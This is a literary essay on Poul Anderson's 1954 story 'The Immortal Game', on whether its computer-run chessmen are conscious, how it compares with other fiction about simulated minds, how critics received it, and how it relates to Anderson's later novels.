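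It seems more likely that the minds are real, and that Anderson has translated what goes on in them, than that Rogard's thoughts are the visitor's daydream. The visitor does imagine something very like those thoughts, but Anderson returns to the battlefield after the conversation, with Flambard surrendering and the lovers reaching for each other, and gives no hint that anyone is imagining it. The visitor speaks of the computers' "own equivalent" of blood, sweat and tears, so what Rogard feels for Evyan may be only a rough equivalent of human love.

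### Death or sleep

If the computers have minds, the story's last sentence is disturbing, because the scientist turns them off without a second thought. Rogard expects this to be death. He tells Mikillati that "it's death for us all if the war ends", although a few moves earlier he felt certain that there would be other wars. Brooks, however, thinks the computers fall into a dreamless sleep and will eventually wake to fight again.

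The scientist's routine supports Brooks. The research depends on game after game, so the computers will come on again, even those of the pieces that died in battle. Carlon will presumably be back on his square, ready to run at Diomes, so when Rogard bids the fallen Carlon "Goodnight, my Carlon, goodnight", he is more accurate than he realises. But Carlon's computer may not stop when he falls, and he may spend the rest of the war awake inside a robot that can no longer move. The guardsman whom Evyan cuts down goes on cursing Mikillati afterwards, and the only switch Anderson mentions is the one at the end.

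Whether the sleepers wake as the same people depends on what the computers keep when switched off. Wiener distinguished two kinds of memory in brains and machines. Short-term memory can consist of signals travelling round a closed circuit, and it lasts only until something clears the circuit. Long-term memory needs a more permanent change, such as a magnetic record in a machine or, he suggested, an altered firing threshold in a nerve cell. Cutting the power would erase the first kind but could leave the second intact. That would fit Rogard's amnesia, which spares facts and skills.

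Wiener also noticed a difference between computers and brains that bears on Rogard's fear. People use a computer for many separate runs and can clear it between them, but a brain never comes close to clearing out its past. He concluded that a brain corresponds to "a single run" of a machine, not to the machine itself. If the scientist's computers are cleared before each game, then one game is equivalent to a whole life, and Rogard is right to dread its end even though the computer would survive.

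There are signs that the computers retain something from earlier games. Shannon observed that a program without a random element always makes the same move in the same position, so two such programs would play one game over and over. The scientist's chessmen evidently don't repeat one game, since he finds it worthwhile to keep them playing and cries out in surprise at the final move. Either they choose moves partly at random, which requires no memory of earlier games, or they learn from their games. Shannon called the inability to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of his own design. In the 1961 edition of his book, Wiener described a machine that would overcome this by stopping every few games to analyze its records and adjust its play.

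Rogard knows that Carlon loves laughter, which suggests he learned it, since it's hard to imagine the scientist typing this into a computer. But the chessmen may also make things up. When the trumpet sounds, Sir Ocher says he had begun to fear he would rust there forever. If the computers were off before the trumpet, he can't have been bored, so his mind probably made up the impatience as he woke.

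Brooks's reading therefore requires that the computers come on again and that Rogard remain Rogard without remembering what happened to him. Many people would accept the second condition, since someone who loses the memory of a day after a blow to the head hasn't died. Rogard's reading requires a stricter view, like John Locke's, that a person's identity extends back only as far as his memory, so whoever wakes at the next trumpet will be a new bishop with the old one's habits.

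Sleep seems the better description, because so much of Rogard's character appears to last from game to game. But the comparison with a blow to the head is a little too comforting. The injured man loses one day out of thousands, while Rogard remembers only the day of this battle and loses all of it when the scientist reaches the switchboard. Even Brooks's version holds only while the research continues, because once the scientist has enough data, he will turn off the computers in exactly the same way and not turn them on again.

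## Earlier and later stories of minds that do not know their world is made

Rogard's fear that everyone will die when the war ends has a precedent in another chess story, Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Tweedledum and Tweedledee show Alice the Red King asleep and tell her that she is only a thing in his dream and would go out like a candle if he woke up. Alice insists that she is real and begins to cry. In the last chapter she is still wondering whether she or the Red King dreamed it all, and Carroll doesn't say.

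Computers play the role in Anderson's story that a dreamer plays in Carroll's. To judge how early Anderson was, it helps to ask of each similar story whether a machine runs the characters' minds, whether a machine also computes their surroundings, and whether the characters find out.

### Before Rogard

Lewis Carroll built *Through the Looking-Glass* around a chess problem in which Alice, a white pawn, crosses the board, becomes a queen and wins. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his living chess pieces "enormously influential", and they probably influenced Anderson's quarrelsome, lovesick officers. But Carroll doesn't explain why his pieces are alive, and he doesn't need to.

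In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), the thinking machine is a chess player instead of a piece. The story opens with the narrator asking the inventor Moxon whether he really believes that a machine thinks. Moxon does and the narrator doubts it, which reverses the roles in Anderson's laboratory scene. Moxon has built an automaton that plays chess, and it strangles him after he checkmates it. Unlike Anderson's pieces, the automaton lives in the same world as its maker and seems to know that it has lost a game of chess.

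In Edmond Hamilton's "Fessenden's Worlds", published in *Weird Tales* in April 1937, the scientist Fessenden creates a miniature universe in his laboratory and inflicts disasters on its inhabited planets to see what happens. A horrified visitor wonders whether somebody is treating our own stars the same way. The inhabitants are living creatures on solid planets, and no computer is involved. Fessenden knows they are alive and torments them anyway, which makes him much guiltier than Anderson's scientist, who thinks he is running a piece of equipment.

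Philip K. Dick's "Impostor" (*Astounding*, June 1953) already had a machine that believes it is a person. The authorities accuse Spence Olham of being a robot bomb, and he spends the story trying to prove them wrong. He turns out to be the bomb, and it explodes when he realizes this. Olham is mistaken only about himself, whereas Rogard is also mistaken about his surroundings.

### Pohl, Brown and the simulated worlds

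The story closest to Anderson's is Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World", which appeared eleven months later. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, January 1955* recounts how Guy Burckhardt wakes up screaming from a dream on June 15th, then wakes up on June 15th again the next day. An explosion has killed everyone in his town, and an advertising man has rebuilt it in miniature on a table top, with copies of the dead people's minds running in tiny robots. He tests advertising campaigns on them, wipes their memories every night and starts the same day again.

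Burckhardt and Rogard are both small robots on a physical model, and each loses his past when somebody resets the experiment. But Burckhardt by chance spends one night in his cellar, where the reset misses him, and he wakes with yesterday's memories intact. This evidence lets him investigate, and he gets as far as the edge of the table. Rogard has only a feeling that there were other wars. Pohl's experimenter also needs his robots to have human minds, because otherwise their reactions to a freezer advertisement would be useless to him, so he can't say, as Anderson's scientist does, that they're only robots.

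Fredric Brown's "Recessional" appeared in *Dude* magazine in March 1960. Its narrator, a chess piece on the winning side, looks forward to peace. Then the battlefield tilts, and the living and the dead slide together into a box. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story "closely similar" to Anderson's, which is a fair description of its mood. Brown borrowed the doomed army that doesn't know its world is made, but his story has no computers and, as the encyclopedia notes, no specific moves.

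John Brunner's *The Squares of the City* (1965) follows a game that Wilhelm Steinitz won against Mikhail Chigorin in Havana in 1892. The pieces are people in a South American capital, where the president and his rival secretly steer them into ruining and killing one another. Brunner's hero, a traffic engineer, eventually discovers that he has been one of the pieces. Unlike Rogard, he has players to be angry with.

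Anderson's story has no computed surroundings, but some stories from the early 1960s do. In Stanisław Lem's story about Professor Corcoran, published in a Polish collection in 1961, each iron box in a row holds an electronic brain, and a machine feeds all the brains the sensations of a world that doesn't exist. One of the brains suspects the truth, and the others in its world think it is mad. In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), an opinion-research firm simulates a whole city to poll its inhabitants. The firm tells one of them what he is because it needs an informant inside. The engineer in charge then discovers that his own city is also a simulation.

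Lem came back to the subject in "Non Serviam" (1971), which he wrote as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb. Dobb creates conscious "personoids" in a computer, in a world made of mathematics, and listens to them argue about whether they have a creator and whether they would owe him anything. One of them concludes that they wouldn't. Dobb doesn't reveal himself to them. He knows that the university will eventually make him switch off the machine, which he calls "the end of the world", and he plans to delay this as long as he can. Anderson's scientist switches off his machine at the end of an ordinary demonstration.

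| Story | Does a machine run the characters' minds? | Does a machine compute their world? | Do they find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Through the Looking-Glass*, 1871 | No | No | Alice hears that she is in a dream and denies it |
| "Fessenden's Worlds", 1937 | No | No | No |
| "Impostor", 1953 | Yes, in Olham's case | No | Yes, as he explodes |
| "The Immortal Game", 1954 | Yes | No | No, though Rogard has suspicions |
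| "The Tunnel under the World", 1955 | Yes | No | Burckhardt does, then loses the memory |
| "Recessional", 1960 | No | No | Only when the box opens |
| Lem's Corcoran story, 1961 | Yes | Yes | One suspects it |
| *Simulacron-3*, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Squares of the City*, 1965 | No | No | Yes |
| "Non Serviam", 1971 | Yes | Yes | They can only argue about it |

Anderson was therefore early in imagining a whole community of machine minds that mistake an experimenter's apparatus for the world, and in telling the story from inside one of them. Others had already written about living chessmen, laboratory universes and robots that believe they are human, and Anderson's story is not about a simulated world. He may not have been the first, since the magazines of the 1940s and 1950s printed thousands of stories and an older example could easily be among them. There is no evidence that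 Pohl, Lem or Galouye took anything from him.

### What readers made of it

The magazine's editors, Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, introduced the story in 1954 as a "tragic epic" with "incomparable romantic sweep". James Blish rejected both descriptions and denied that it was science fiction. According to *James Blish On Poul Anderson*, besides objecting to the real game as a straitjacket, he found the chessmen clumsily personified and the computers a parenthetical excuse for it. He thought turning the invented names back into chess terms led the reader out of the story. He also recommended that the editors reprint Carl Gentile's "Danish Gambit" to "take the taste of the Anderson out" of readers' mouths.

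Blish was probably criticizing the editors as much as Anderson. According to Black Gate's *Sour Bill* (2026), he chose stories for his column as a rough sample of what the magazines were printing, and came to blame editors for weak writing because writers whose faults get into print have no reason to correct them. One fault he looked for was repeated statements, and in Anderson's story he picked out "Good! Oh, good, my Queen!" as a sign of automatic writing. Anderson's human-sounding battle prose has the same habit throughout, and he gives no hint that he intended the repetition to suggest a machine, although a machine might well repeat itself.

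Blish's model of a good chess story was *Through the Looking-Glass*. This is a strange choice, because Blish also wanted the game itself to be good, and Carroll admitted in a preface that Red and White do not strictly take turns. But Carroll did invent a game to suit his story, and Blish seems to have cared most about that.

Blish's book dates the review to autumn 1953, several months before the cover date of the magazine that published the story. Fancyclopedia's entry on *Sky Hook*, the amateur magazine that carried his column, lists issues for Autumn 1953, Winter 1953 and Spring 1954. Magazines usually went on sale some weeks before their cover dates, so the review more likely appeared in the winter issue, unless Blish saw the story before it was published.

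Boucher evidently still thought highly of the story, since he included it in the magazine's "best of" volume in 1955. Groff Conklin reviewed that volume in *Galaxy* in May, according to Author Wars' *The Best from Fantasy and Science Fiction, Fourth Series*.

Later opinion is also divided. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds a "slightly forced pathos" in both Anderson's story and Brown's. The complaint is reasonable for the romance, because Rogard adores Evyan from the first page and the two barely speak. It fits the ending less well, because Anderson doesn't comment on the switch and the scientist doesn't notice anything to be sad about.

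Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes the 1993 edition of *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in which Brian Stableford and Peter Nicholls suggested that a typical folly of novice writers was the space battle whose heroes turn out, in the last line, to be icons in a computer game. They mentioned Brown's "Recessional" as a similar story that editors had nevertheless often reprinted, and did not include Anderson's story in the criticism. The current version of the entry, "Games and Sports", softens the remark, so that such stories only "seemed for a time" to be the typical folly.

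Anderson's story would withstand the criticism anyway. Any chess player can recognise the game almost at once from the title and the coloured squares, so the surprise is the computers, and Anderson reveals them before the last line.

Of the critics, Charles Gramlich praises the story most warmly. In Black Gate he names two masterpieces in *Pawn to Infinity*, Anderson's story and Roger Zelazny's "Unicorn Variation", which also follows a real game. He admires Anderson's story mainly because he finds the 1851 game beautiful and thinks Anderson does it justice. Blish's view is nearly the opposite, but both men judge the story by what it does with chess. Blish dismissed the computers and Gramlich doesn't mention them, although Anderson was ahead of most other writers in that part of the story.

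Anderson told Blish that his point was obvious but didn't say what it was. Chess passages in his other fiction may help. In *The Long Way Home*, which *Astounding* serialised in 1955, a man watches a human and an alien bent over a chessboard, "caught in the trap of some ages-dead Persian". In *The Game of Empire* (1985), the ageing secret agent Dominic Flandry speaks of a game "of empire, of life", which people play move by move without seeing far ahead, and wonders what the score will be when the pieces go back into the box. These are characters' thoughts, and neither passage mentions Rogard, but they make it more likely that the chessmen stand for people living under rules that somebody else made long ago.

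### The lonely computer of Wayland

Flandry meets a set of robot chessmen in *A Circus of Hells* (1970). A mining company has installed a conscious computer on Wayland, a metal-rich moon where people could not stay comfortably. Then civilisation collapses, everyone forgets about Wayland, and the computer spends centuries with nothing to do. It builds robots shaped like chess pieces and has them fight. Brooks's essay on Anderson's use of chess quotes the description of a white knight as a golden machine about the size of a man, with batlike wings, two hoofed legs and a lance.

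Flandry works out that the computer did this to stay sane. With such a powerful mind, only routine work and no new input, it was suffering as people do in sensory deprivation, so it made something "complicated and unpredictable to watch". The scientist in "The Immortal Game" also liked his chessmen to surprise him, but he wanted data.

Because of this change, Wayland's computer, unlike Rogard, knows what it is, what chess is and why the war is going on. Rogard dreads the end of the game, whereas the computer would suffer if the games stopped altogether and it was left alone with its routine. Flandry, unlike the scientist, assumes that a computer can be lonely, and shivers at the thought. The company that left a conscious mind in such a place is to blame, but it has been gone for centuries and nobody can hold it to account.

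The robots again raise the question of whether chess pieces have minds of their own. The narrator supposes that the knight's muzzle may hold its own computer. If so, the knight could be in Rogard's position, with a lonely machine in place of the scientist. Brooks's only real criticism of the novel is that Anderson shows too little of the Wayland computer. Anderson also shows too little of its chessmen.

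### Genesis

Anderson wrote about simulated worlds near the end of his life, in *Genesis* (2000), which grew out of a 1995 novella. The novel won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award in 2001 and was, according to SF Encyclopedia, his first to win a science fiction award of any stature.

The novel takes place mostly in the very distant future, when an artificial intelligence called Gaia looks after the Earth. Gaia runs simulated histories, some close to the real past and others that diverge from it, in enough detail that the people in them are conscious. They live through wars and epidemics without knowing that they and their world are simulated. Each history ends when Gaia has no more use for it.

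Gaia does the same job as the scientist, but it lacks his excuse because it knows that its people have minds. It runs them because it wants to understand human beings, much as Pohl's advertising man needed real reactions. The suffering is also on a much larger scale. Rogard's side has sixteen pieces and its war ends in 23 moves, while one of Gaia's histories contains whole nations and may last for generations.

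Anderson also made the experimenter answerable to others. Other artificial intelligences across the galaxy have grown suspicious of Gaia and send an envoy to Earth. Christian Brannock, a man whose mind has survived in machines since his death, travels with it. He enters the simulated histories with Laurinda Ashcroft, a woman whom Gaia has preserved in the same way. They meet the people there, realise that the pain is real, and object. The visitor in the 1954 story has the same suspicion about the chessmen, but he never speaks to one and doesn't protest when the scientist walks to the switchboard.
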